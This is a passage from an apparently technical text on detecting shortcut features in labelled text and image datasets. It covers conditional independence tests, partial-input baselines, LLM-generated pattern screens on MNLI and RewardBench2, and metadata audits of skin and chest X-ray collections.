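Even a correct false discovery rate is an average over many possible datasets. If 500 irrelevant words nearly always appear together, a screen will tend to flag all of them or none. Most datasets would then produce no false alarms from this group and a few would produce 500, which could still average out to an acceptable rate. Checking how strongly the flagged features correlate with one another is therefore useful before counting them as separate findings.

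### Finding the shortcut among related features

Correlated features also make a flag hard to interpret. Chest tubes had a correlation of 0.63 with pneumothorax in the balanced set of X-rays. A second feature, such as a mark showing that staff took the X-ray at the bedside, might have a correlation of 0.8 with tubes and no other connection to pneumothorax. Its correlation with the label would then be 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.50, with a z-score of about 35. A screen would flag both features, and their correlations with the label alone would not show that the mark is associated with pneumothorax only through tubes.

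The standard remedy is partial correlation, which Gong and colleagues use to decide whether a new feature adds anything to those already selected.

1. Predict the new feature from the selected features with a linear regression, and keep the errors.
2. Predict the label from the selected features in the same way, and keep the errors.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of errors.

The partial correlation of the bedside mark given the tube is zero, so the mark adds nothing once the tube is known. This test works only if the tube is recorded accurately. Suppose the recorded tube has a correlation of 0.9 with the real one, and the recording errors are unrelated to everything else. The partial correlation of the bedside mark is then 0.17, and with 4,758 images its z-score is more than 11. The mark now seems to predict pneumothorax independently, but only because it helps to reveal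 tubes that are missing from the record.

When two features nearly always occur together, even perfect records of both may not be enough to separate their effects. If they differ in only 25 of 5,000 images, any comparison between them depends on those 25. A screen should then report the features as a group. A model trained on the data may use either feature or both. The dataset alone cannot show which, so finding out requires examples in which only one feature changes.

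### Testing a feature while holding the content fixed

Ideally, a screen would test whether a feature still predicts the label among examples that are the same in whatever the label should measure. If raters prefer the longer of two equally good answers, the label depends on length itself, which points to bias in the labelling. A chest drain, by contrast, correlates with the label only because of its connection to the disease, so it should not predict a correctly assigned label among patients whose lungs are in the same state. In statistical terms, the drain and the label are conditionally independent given the state of the lungs.

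Testing for conditional independence is much harder than testing for ordinary independence. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove a limit that applies when content is measured on a continuous scale. If a test has at most a 5% false alarm rate in every case where conditional independence holds, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real dependence, whatever the sample size. Such a test does no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

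An ordinary permutation test shuffles the labels among all examples. A test that holds content fixed would have to shuffle them only among examples with identical content, and when content is measured on a continuous scale, no two examples are identical. The analyst therefore has to assume that examples with similar content behave similarly, which can be wrong. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two variables that each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of a third variable plus their own random noise. The relationship between the two disappears when that digit is held fixed, but to someone who doesn't know to look at the digit, they seem strongly related and the third variable seems irrelevant.

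The problem is easier if the content has only a few possible values. Shah and Peters note that one can then test for ordinary independence within each value and combine the results. Sorting a continuous quality into a few grades only partly solves the problem, because longer answers may still be slightly better than shorter ones within a grade. Describing the content with more attributes makes the groups smaller. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, which would leave an average of fewer than five of the 4,758 X-rays in each. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) warns that most tests lose power sharply as the number of such attributes grows.

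Another way around the theorem is to know how the feature depends on the content. If a website shows two answers in random order, each has a 50% chance of appearing first, whatever its quality. A test can then redraw the order many times and check whether raters favour the first position more than chance would explain. For features that nobody randomised, the analyst has to estimate how the feature depends on the content. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that estimation errors can raise the false alarm rate, though usually by less than the existing worst-case bounds suggest.

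Shah and Peters propose a test, the generalised covariance measure, that relies on good predictions instead. It resembles partial correlation but allows any regression method:

1. Predict the feature from the measured content, and keep the errors.
2. Predict the label from the measured content, and keep the errors.
3. Multiply the two errors for each example.
4. Divide the average product by its standard error to get a z-score.

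The main requirement is that both regressions closely estimate the true average of the feature or label at each level of content. More precisely, the product of the mean squared errors of these estimates has to shrink faster than 1/*n*. With 10,000 examples, and a feature and label scaled to variance 1, each mean squared error should be well below 0.01. These errors exclude the natural variation around the true averages.

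He and colleagues find that errors in these regressions are the main source of false alarms in a wider family of tests that nearly includes this one, and that tuning a test to detect more kinds of dependence tends to increase false alarms. The generalised covariance measure is less sensitive because it averages over all the content. If raters reward length on easy questions and penalise it equally on hard ones, the products can cancel out and the test will miss the dependence. A weighted version can detect such cases, but only if the weights distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

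These tests also depend on how accurately content is measured. As with the imperfect record of chest tubes, an imperfect score for answer quality will make length seem to matter even if raters care only about quality, because length is correlated with aspects of quality that the score misses. A useful check is to create an artificial feature from the measured content plus random noise and run the same test on it. If the test repeatedly flags this feature, the regressions are not accurate enough. Passing the check does not show that the content measure is adequate. Judging that requires knowledge of how people produced the labels.

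## Screening labelled text

The tests described so far all need a candidate feature, and text has too many to list, including words, phrases, lengths, punctuation, and relations between sentences. The screening methods that take the least work avoid a long list and check whether part of the input, or a handful of counts, predicts the label when it should not. Ranking every word takes slightly more work. The most thorough method uses a language model to propose patterns, tests them statistically, and edits them out of the text to see whether a trained model's answers change.

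### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is a model given only a part of the input that should not be enough for the task. If the model does better than chance, that part contains a shortcut.

The best-known example comes from SNLI, where each label describes how the second sentence of a pair (the hypothesis) relates to the first (the premise), so the hypothesis alone should not reveal the label. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it was right about 67% of the time. Guessing among three equally common labels would be right 33% of the time. The hypotheses contained clues such as the word "nobody". Poliak and colleagues extended the finding to ten datasets in the same year.

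To run such a baseline:

1. Choose a part of the input from which a person could not work out the answer. This can be one of two sentences, the answer without its question, or a metadata field.
2. Split the data by group.
3. Train a simple classifier on that part, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. To compare several datasets, use the AUC.
4. Run the same code with shuffled labels. When Verma did this in the audit of a fake-news collection, the AUC was 0.497, so the code itself was not leaking the answers.
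5. If the baseline beats chance, remove features one at a time to find out which ones it depends on.

A dataset can contain a shortcut even when a partial-input baseline fails, because the shortcut may lie in how the parts of the input relate to each other. In MNLI, sentence pairs that share many words are more likely to be labelled "entailment", but neither sentence alone reveals the overlap. Even when the baseline succeeds, a model given the whole input may not use the shortcut.

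### Surface features in truthfulness benchmarks

TruthfulQA is a widely used test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Test-takers could exploit its original multiple-choice format by picking the odd one out, so in 2025 its creators released a version with one true and one false answer to each question. Namjoo and colleagues examined the 790 pairs of answers in this version without looking at the questions. They described each answer by six features:

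- the number of negation words
- whether the answer begins with a negation
- the rate of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average word length
- the share of words that are distinct

A logistic regression, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of the features, classified 68.9% of answers correctly with an AUC of 0.715. The researchers kept both answers to a question on the same side of each split. When they randomly swapped the labels within pairs many times, the AUC averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017. The AUC with the actual labels is about 13 standard deviations above that average.

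Most of the signal came from negation. "No" appeared in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592. Negation is often appropriate because the questions are about misconceptions, and the true answer is often that nothing happens. But a model biased toward negative answers would score well on this test even without any factual knowledge.

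Namjoo and colleagues tested whether classifiers learn these cues. They used nine pre-trained language models to convert TruthfulQA answers into numerical representations, and trained a classifier on each model's representations to recognise true answers. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and extra length, and the true answer was a plain positive statement. Five of the nine classifiers did worse than guessing. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B was right 27% of the time, compared with 63% on 131 pairs written without regard to surface features.

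The questions in the two sets also differ, so retraining provides better evidence. The team removed the pairs that contributed most to the leak, which left 476 pairs with an AUC of 0.528. The Llama classifier trained on these reached 45% accuracy on the reversed pairs, compared with 24% when trained on random sets of 476 pairs. Eight of the nine classifiers improved, and three of the improvements remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests.

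The same six features predicted the labels of several other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spot an invented answer | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Spot an invented medical answer | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Pick the true answer | 0.715 |
| MNLI | Relate two sentences | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Relate two sentences | 0.591 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Choose a practical solution | 0.509 |

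In HaluEval QA, the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Reusing the data spreads the problem to other benchmarks. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, and the six features predict their labels with an AUC of 0.971.

A low AUC rules out only the shortcuts that these features can capture. SNLI has an AUC of just 0.591, even though a classifier that uses the words of the hypothesis gets two thirds of the labels right.

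A more powerful baseline finds more patterns, but its results are harder to interpret. Namjoo and colleagues cite Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model on the TruthfulQA answers without the questions and reached 83% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from knowledge, because a model can recognise "the Earth is flat" as false without seeing a question. A classifier that uses only six counts and averages cannot do this, so its success is clearer evidence of a shortcut.

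### A fake-news corpus with two house styles

The collection that Verma audited combines 21,417 real articles from a single news agency, Reuters, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Text classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it.

Verma first trained a classifier on the subject field alone. It achieved a perfect score because every real article has one of two subject values and every fake article has one of six others. The agency's name is also an obvious marker in the text, appearing in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.

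These clues are easy to remove, but removing them made little difference. A simple text classifier without the subject field had an F1 score of 0.994. After Verma deleted the agency's name and the duplicate articles, it still scored 0.981. Training on only 543 articles, 2% of the training data, gave 0.933. The words with the most weight suggest that the classifier was recognising how each publisher writes. Real articles contain "said" and the names of weekdays, as news agency reports do, while fake ones contain "video" and "featured image".

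A random split could not reveal this, so Verma also tested on subjects absent from the training data. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones, fell from 0.9995 to 0.948 for the best simple classifier. DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, scored higher than the simple classifier on the random split but fell further, to an average of 0.861 over five training runs. Splitting by date hardly changed either model's score, presumably because the publishers kept their styles throughout the period.

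The hardest test was LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements. The classifiers' AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than labelling every statement real. LIAR's statements average 18 words, while the articles average 415, so the difference in length may explain some of this failure.

### What rankings of single words miss

The usual next step is to rank words by their association with a label, for example by pointwise mutual information (PMI). In a balanced dataset, if 60% of the examples containing a word are positive, the word's PMI with the positive label is log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.26 bits. The z-test from *Competency Problems* handles rare words better, but both methods score each word separately, so they can miss several kinds of shortcut.

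Testing words one at a time can miss a shortcut shared by several interchangeable words. Suppose ten different negation words each occur in eight examples, six of them contradictions, in a dataset where half the examples are contradictions. A word unrelated to the label would have at least six contradictions in its eight examples about 14% of the time, so testing each word separately would flag none of the ten. If the words occur in different examples, a single feature for "contains any of these words" covers 80 examples, 60 of them contradictions. The probability of at least 60 contradictions by chance is about 0.000004.

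A screen that checks each word separately against the label can miss relations between two texts. The word "dog" in a hypothesis may reveal nothing about the label on its own, yet entailment may be more likely if "dog" is also in the premise. The screen also misses length, the number of bullet points and other formatting unless someone adds them to the list of features to check.

A ranking can also find many of the right words without showing how far the problem extends. Verma ranked words by their weight in the fake-news classifier, deleted the top ones and retrained the classifier. The F1 score, initially 0.981, was still 0.960 after 100 deletions and 0.926 after 1,000, so removing the flagged words left most of the shortcut in place.

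### Generating patterns and testing them

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe an automated screen that can test groups of words, relations between texts, and lengths. It expresses each candidate feature as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example. One such pattern is true if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. On MNLI, the search for patterns had eight steps:

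1. **Propose.** The researchers drew 5,000 training examples with equal numbers of each label. They gave the language model GPT-4o the sentences in batches of 40, along with a definition of the task but no labels, and asked for up to five superficial patterns per batch. This produced 625 candidates.
2. **Merge similar descriptions.** This left 395.
3. **Repair the code.** They ran each expression on the examples that had suggested it. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the results matched the description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty expressions. After two rounds, 301 remained.
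4. **Merge similar behaviour.** They combined patterns that had similar descriptions and were true for many of the same examples, leaving 172.
5. **Test.** On 70% of the examples, they tested every pattern against each of the three labels, 516 tests in all. To pass, an association had to be significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5% and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
6. **Test again.** The associations that passed had to be significant on the other 30% of the examples as well, again with an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
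7. **Filter.** They set limits on a pattern's coverage (the share of the label's examples that have the pattern) and precision (the share of the pattern's examples that have the label). The filter drops patterns with more than 90% coverage or less than 35% precision.
8. **Select.** They grouped patterns that tend to occur together, kept the best of each group, and chose the ten with the highest combined score for odds ratio, coverage and precision.

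The statistical test was Fisher's exact test, which treats the row and column totals of a two-by-two table as fixed and sums the probabilities of all tables at least as extreme as the observed one. Like the exact binomial test, it stays accurate for rare patterns.

Withholding the labels keeps GPT-4o from choosing patterns just because they happen to match the labels in this sample. However, researchers had been writing about the biases in MNLI for years before GPT-4o appeared, and its training data probably included some of that work. Finding these biases again is therefore weaker evidence than finding unknown ones would be.

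The coverage limit is meant to exclude patterns that are part of a label's definition, but it can also exclude the worst shortcuts. In the fake-news corpus, the agency's name appears in 99.2% of real articles, so the limit would exclude it. The limit is optional, and anyone who uses it should read the list of patterns it excludes.

These are the ten patterns that the screen selected, with the results of the later tests on BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pre-training:

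| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Coverage | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | Yes | Yes |
| More than half of the shorter sentence's words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | Yes | Yes |
| More than 40% of all distinct words in common | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | Yes | Yes |
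| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | Yes | No |
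| A word like "all" in one sentence, a word like "never" in the other | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | Not shown | Not shown |

The list is less varied than it looks. Three patterns measure word overlap, six involve negation or absolute words, and one measures length.

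The odds ratios are hard to interpret without the other columns. The coverage and precision of the first pattern imply that about three quarters of all pairs have more than two words in common. Seeing the pattern therefore raises the probability of entailment only from 33% to 39%, while not seeing it lowers the probability to about 16%. The last pattern has the highest odds ratio and the highest combined score, but its coverage and precision imply that it occurred in only about six of the 1,500 examples in the second test, five of them contradictions.

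### Editing the patterns out

The last two columns of the table come from experiments on the trained models. Ravuru and Srivastava first ran a quick check on examples that have a pattern but not its associated label. If a model predicts that label more often for these examples than for examples without the pattern, it may be relying on the pattern. All ten patterns passed this check for both models.

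They then asked GPT-4o to make counterfactual edits, small changes that remove the pattern but leave the correct label unchanged. The pattern's code checked that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the edited pair without being told the answer, to check that the label still held. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited if removing it lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

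BERT met this standard for nine patterns, with average falls of 7 to 15 points. RoBERTa met it for six of the nine, and its probabilities changed by less than 3 points for the other three. Two models trained on the same data can therefore use different shortcuts.

It is unclear whether BERT uses the tenth pattern. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, a larger drop than for two of the patterns that BERT exploited. But the test had only 27 edited pairs, and a test that small would detect an effect of this size about a third of the time. Ravuru and Srivastava consider the result consistent with a model that ignores the pattern, but it is also consistent with one that uses it.

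The edits themselves can make a pattern seem more or less important than it is. In the one example that the researchers print in full, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one knows" with "cannot" and "unknown". The code accepted this because "cannot" is not on its list of negation words, but a model that responds to negation could still recognise the negation. Edits like this would make the pattern seem less important.

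Other edits change the correct label. In a manual check of 50 accepted edits of MNLI examples, five did not fully preserve the label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". A good model should then lower its probability for the old label. If 10% of all edits had this problem, they alone could cause a fall of up to 10 points. This is a less likely explanation for the three patterns that only BERT exploited, because RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed on the same edits.

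When an example had several of the patterns, the edit usually removed them all, and the full effect was counted for each one. The measured fall is therefore an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes, and the nine results for BERT are not independent.

A separate test, HANS, supports the conclusion for word overlap. Its sentence pairs are designed to mislead models that rely on overlap. When the hypothesis reused the premise's words but did not follow from it, BERT was right only 9.5% of the time on average, while RoBERTa was right 80.5% of the time.

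### The sentiment control

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the screen on SST-2 and IMDB, two collections of film reviews labelled positive or negative. It selected ten patterns for each, nearly all lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred often enough to test. BERT exploited none of them, and removing them changed its probabilities by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on IMDB.

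The researchers expected this result, because these words express the sentiment that the label is meant to measure. The result shows that BERT does not depend on those particular words, though it may still use them. An edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to express the criticism in some other way, and BERT can use that wording too. The result also shows why a screen should not stop at step 8, since the statistical tests gave these patterns odds ratios as high as those of real shortcuts. The control used only one model and one training run.

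### Comparison with single words

The researchers compared their patterns with a PMI ranking on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that people labelled as toxic or not. Models trained on it tend to treat mentions of certain groups as a sign of toxicity. The dataset has labels for eight such identities, including Christian, Muslim, Black and LGBTQ, but none of the methods used these identity labels to search for features.

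The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, and none named a group. Six of the ten patterns from the new screen contained identity terms, which together covered all eight identities except "male" and "female". Insults are stronger evidence of toxicity than group names, so they fill the top of a ranking by strength even though a model should use them.

To test whether the difference matters, the researchers used each method's features to divide the training data into groups, balanced the groups, and retrained the last layer of BERT. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each identity and reported the lowest of the 16 accuracies. The original model scored 59.0%. Grouping by the top PMI words raised this to about 65%, as did grouping by patterns from a language model without statistical testing. PMI words that had passed the statistical tests gave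 68.2%, and the full screen gave 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that an earlier study achieved with human labels for the groups.

The advantage of the new patterns depended on the repair method. Another method trains the main model alongside a simple model that captures the bias. With that method, the new patterns gave 66.0% and the PMI words gave 69.3%.

CivilComments also shows that a feature can pass the editing test and still be legitimate evidence. The pattern with the largest effect on BERT was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered the probability of the toxic label by 67 points.

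### Patterns in preference data

The search for patterns also works without a trained model. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to RewardBench2, a benchmark of prompts with answers marked as chosen or rejected, and ran it separately on each of six subsets:

| Subset | Pattern | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Answer longer than 300 words | Rejected answers | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected answers | 6.11 |
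| Safety | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Chosen answers | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen answers | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen answers | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen answers | 2.83 |
| Ties | Answer much longer than the prompt | Rejected answers | 2.00 |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates | – | – |

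The safety results are the hardest to judge. Refusing is often the right response to a request for someone's personal details, so an odds ratio of 161 may mostly reflect correct labels. The apology is more suspicious, since a refusal doesn't need one. The opening phrase in the mathematics subset has nothing to do with whether the solution is correct, so a model that learned to reward it would be using a shortcut.

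In the Ties subset, the names of Harry Potter houses also appeared more often in chosen answers, with an odds ratio of 3.6. This pattern probably comes from one or a few questions that each have several correct answers. Fisher's test treats these answers as independent examples, and the screen has no step that groups them by prompt, so a user should add one for data like this.

### What true-or-false patterns cannot express

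Every candidate in this screen must be a rule that code can check in the text. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes shortcuts based on meaning, topic or style. In the fake-news corpus, for example, code can find the agency's name, but the difference in house style is spread over thousands of words, each adding a little evidence. The rules also cannot represent a property of the whole dataset, such as one label being more common than another.

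Turning a quantity into a yes-or-no feature also loses information. The rule "longer than 300 words" treats answers of 301 and 2,000 words alike, and it would miss a preference for answers of medium length.

Finally, the screen can test only the patterns that the language model proposes. When it found nothing in the instruction-following subset, the researchers could not tell whether the data was clean or the model had proposed the wrong patterns. Repeating the search with a second model can help. When gpt-oss-120b, an open model, replaced GPT-4o in the search on MNLI, it proposed nine of the original ten patterns. The final lists were similar, but the new one lacked two of the patterns that compare the sentences.

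### Choosing a method

A partial-input baseline is worth running on any labelled text because it takes minutes and can show that the dataset is unusable, which makes further screening unnecessary. Verma's 20 tests with simple classifiers took about 12 minutes on one computer. The dollar amounts below are what Ravuru and Srivastava paid to run the language models on 5,000 MNLI examples.

| Suspected feature | Method | Approximate cost |
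|---|---|---|
| Metadata, or one part of the input that gives away the label | Partial-input baseline | Minutes on one computer |
| Length, negation or hedging | Simple classifier on a few counted features | Minutes on one computer |
| Particular words | Word ranking with a z-score or exact test, a minimum count and a minimum effect size | Minutes on one computer |
| Style of a source or topic | Test on sources or topics absent from the training data | Minutes for a simple classifier |
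| Groups of words, formatting or relations between texts | Generated patterns, tested on two separate parts of the data | $2.40 |
| Any of these patterns, when the question is whether a model uses it | Counterfactual edits | A further $7.10, plus the trained model |

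## Screening image datasets

A screen for text can express a candidate feature such as "contains a negation word" in one line of code. Nothing so simple exists for "contains a chest drain", because an image file holds only pixel values, and testing pixels one at a time misses patterns that a model can combine. The candidate features have to come from metadata stored with the images, from networks trained to recognise a particular property, or from the representations and captions that existing models produce. The main methods differ in what they need and what they return:

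| Method | Needs, besides the images | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata audit | Labels and recorded attributes | Two scores for each attribute |
| Trained detector | Examples that people have marked | A new attribute for every image |
| Certified detector | Labels, and a collection thought to be free of the shortcut | An AUC for one suspected property |
| Variational autoencoder | Labels and a human judge | Pictures of the factors that best separate the labels |
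| Embedding tests | Labels, recorded attributes and a pre-trained model | A count of the tests that detect each attribute |
| Class components | Labels, a trained classifier and a human judge | Objects or backgrounds that the classifier ties to a class |
| Captions | A captioning model, a language model and a model to audit | Words that are unusually common for the images the model ranks highest |

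### Utility and detectability

Metadata is the easiest source of candidate shortcuts, since hospitals and cameras already record much of it. But a model given only pixels can exploit a recorded attribute only if it can be inferred from them. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow et al., 2023) therefore gives each attribute two scores. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label. Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. The paper rescales both so that 0 means no more information than chance would produce and 1 is the maximum.

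Utility needs only a table of attributes and labels. Estimating detectability takes four steps:

1. Divide the images into folds, usually three, with all of a patient's images in the same fold.
2. For each fold, train a network on the other folds to predict the attribute, and record its predictions for the fold left out. Every image then has a prediction from a network that never trained on it.
3. Measure the mutual information between the predicted and the true attribute among images with the same label, and average over the labels.
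4. Repeat step 3 about 1,000 times with the attribute shuffled among images that share a label. The attribute counts as detectable if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

Step 3 compares images with the same label because the label can reveal the attribute. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this by inventing an attribute that existed only in the metadata and correlated with cancer. Networks still predicted it well above chance because they could detect cancer, which correlated with it. Among images with the same diagnosis, the predictions had no relation to the attribute.

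The successor to this method is G-AUDIT, which Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues also apply to text and tables in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025). They train a separate network for each label value, so that the networks cannot use differences between the labels. As they describe it, they then pool the predictions before measuring the mutual information, so the result can still reflect those differences. Suppose one camera took 80% of the malignant images and 20% of the benign ones, but nothing in the images shows which camera took them. A network trained only on malignant images would always guess that camera, a network trained only on benign images never would, and the pooled guesses would be right 80% of the time. Measuring the mutual information within each label avoids this.

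Drenkow and colleagues hold the label fixed only when what it describes affects the input, as a disease affects an X-ray. When the label is a consequence of the input, holding it fixed can make unrelated factors appear associated. For example, injury and disease may be unrelated among patients in general, but among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease.

### Ranking three attributes

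Here is an invented collection of 1,000 skin images, half malignant and half benign, with three recorded attributes:

| Attribute | Malignant images with it | Benign images with it | Utility | Network's accuracy within each diagnosis | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken with camera A | 350 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 0.12 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Referred by a specialist | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.28 | No better than guessing | 0 |
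| Ruler in the picture | 260 of 500 | 240 of 500 | 0.001 | 99% | 0.92 |

The label has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the camera reduces this to 0.88 bits, so the camera's utility is 0.12. Some uncertainty about the attribute remains once the diagnosis is known, and detectability is the share of it that the network's prediction removes.

The camera is the greatest risk because it scores high on both measures. The ruler is easy to see but almost useless for predicting the diagnosis, and the difference of 20 images could easily be chance. The referral has the highest utility, but a model that receives only the image cannot exploit it. It would rank first if the model also received the patient's record. Without step 3, the referral would have seemed visible in the images, because a network that recognises cancer correctly in 90% of images would guess the referral correctly in 74% of them (0.9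 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

Both papers plot utility against detectability, with one point per attribute. The attributes to investigate first are those that score high on both measures. Pavlak and colleagues leave age out of their ranking because it affects the risk of skin cancer, which makes it legitimate evidence.

### Results on planted artefacts

Pavlak and colleagues tested their method on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions from two sites. They kept one image per lesion, leaving 7,387, and added artefacts such as JPEG compression and random noise.

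To see how utility affects a classifier, they heavily compressed 1,000 images and made the compression steadily more common among malignant ones. They then tested the classifiers on a worst case, in which every benign image had the artefact and no malignant image did. As utility rose, the AUC quickly fell below 0.5, meaning the classifiers tended to rank benign lesions as more suspicious than malignant ones.

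The screen classed 32 of 36 combinations of artefact and bias as detectable. The other four all involved very light compression, which barely changed the classifiers' AUC, so missing them did no harm. In a separate test with noise too faint for people to see, a network identified the noisy images with an AUC of 0.71, and the screen flagged the noise. When the noise was ten times weaker, the AUC was 0.53 and the screen did not flag the noise. Among artefacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones caused larger losses, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80.

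These experiments show that the screen measures visibility well, but not that it can discover an unknown artefact, because the researchers gave it a record of which images they had altered.

The experiments also show that conditional detectability falls as utility rises, because less of the attribute remains to be predicted once the label is known. In the COVID-19 data with a separate source for each label, all images with the same label come from the same source, so the source's conditional detectability would be zero even though markings on the film reveal it. An attribute with a utility close to 1 therefore needs investigation even if its conditional detectability is low.

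### Results on real datasets

Among the attributes recorded for HAM10000, the source of the image was the greatest concern, ahead of skin colour, rulers and the purple ink that doctors use to mark lesions. Drenkow and colleagues then applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, after excluding any with missing attributes. The last column shows the F1 score of the network that predicted each attribute:

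| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.952 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.918 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.510 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.292 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.288 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.736 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.538 |

The three riskiest attributes describe how the images were collected, so an audit limited to patients' characteristics would have missed them. Image height can indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the networks must have detected the original height from other traces.

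Ranking the attributes by F1 score would have given a different order. Sex has a higher F1 score than image width, mainly because guessing between two values is easier than guessing among many. Mutual information adjusted for chance allows a fairer comparison.

With two equally common labels, a yes-or-no attribute with a utility of 0.05 matches the label 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added a fully visible mark to images, varied its utility, trained classifiers, and tested them on images in which the mark pointed to the wrong label. At utilities like those of the top attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly an upper limit, since it assumes a perfectly visible attribute and a complete reversal of its relationship with the label.

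Data collection was also a concern in the other datasets. In a set of 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for stigmatising language, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of the three tasks. In a table of 34,386 intensive care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were indicators that a measurement was missing. Whether staff took a patient's temperature can indicate how ill they thought the patient was.

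### What a metadata audit gets wrong

The most serious limitation of an audit is that it can test only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that their method would have found the chest drain shortcut automatically, but it could have done so only if someone had recorded which patients had drains.

Records can also be wrong or incomplete. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, checked a metadata field that should describe how the X-ray was taken. The field gave the view direction for only 56.5% of images, and in 2.9% of those it would have led a user to file a side view as a frontal one. Errors unrelated to the label usually make both scores too low. Errors or gaps that are more common under one label can produce a false alarm.

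A weak network misses attributes that a stronger model could detect. On the intensive care data, detectability varied between types of model, and more powerful models did not always detect more, so Drenkow and colleagues suggest using several types. Splitting one patient's images across folds, by contrast, makes attributes such as sex look more detectable than they are.

### Training a detector for an unrecorded feature

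If people suspect that a visible feature missing from the metadata is a shortcut, they can label it in a sample of images and train a network to detect it in the rest. The network's output is then another attribute to test. Selby and colleagues built a set of such tools for chest X-rays, including detectors for text, markings and poor image quality, using data from 39 centres in seven countries.

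Such detectors work much better for some defects than for others. The tool that finds and erases text and markings failed partly or completely on only 2.7% of images. It also painted over part of the lungs in about 0.5% of images, where it misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as markings. The quality detector found only 34% of the poor images because it missed scratches and dead pixels. When the team excluded images with those defects, the detector found all the remaining poor images.

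A detector's errors distort a screen most when its error rate differs between labels, for example if the detector misses more chest drains in patients without a collapsed lung.

### Certified detectors

Marking examples by hand is impractical for properties such as sharpness and contrast, which vary continuously and affect the whole image. These properties differ between hospitals because of equipment, settings and manufacturers' software. They are also hard to separate from the disease, which appears as a pattern of contrast.

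Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, avoid this problem by training their detectors on healthy patients only:

1. They divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves at random, and changed the sharpness of one half.
2. They trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since no image showed disease, the network could only learn the change in sharpness.
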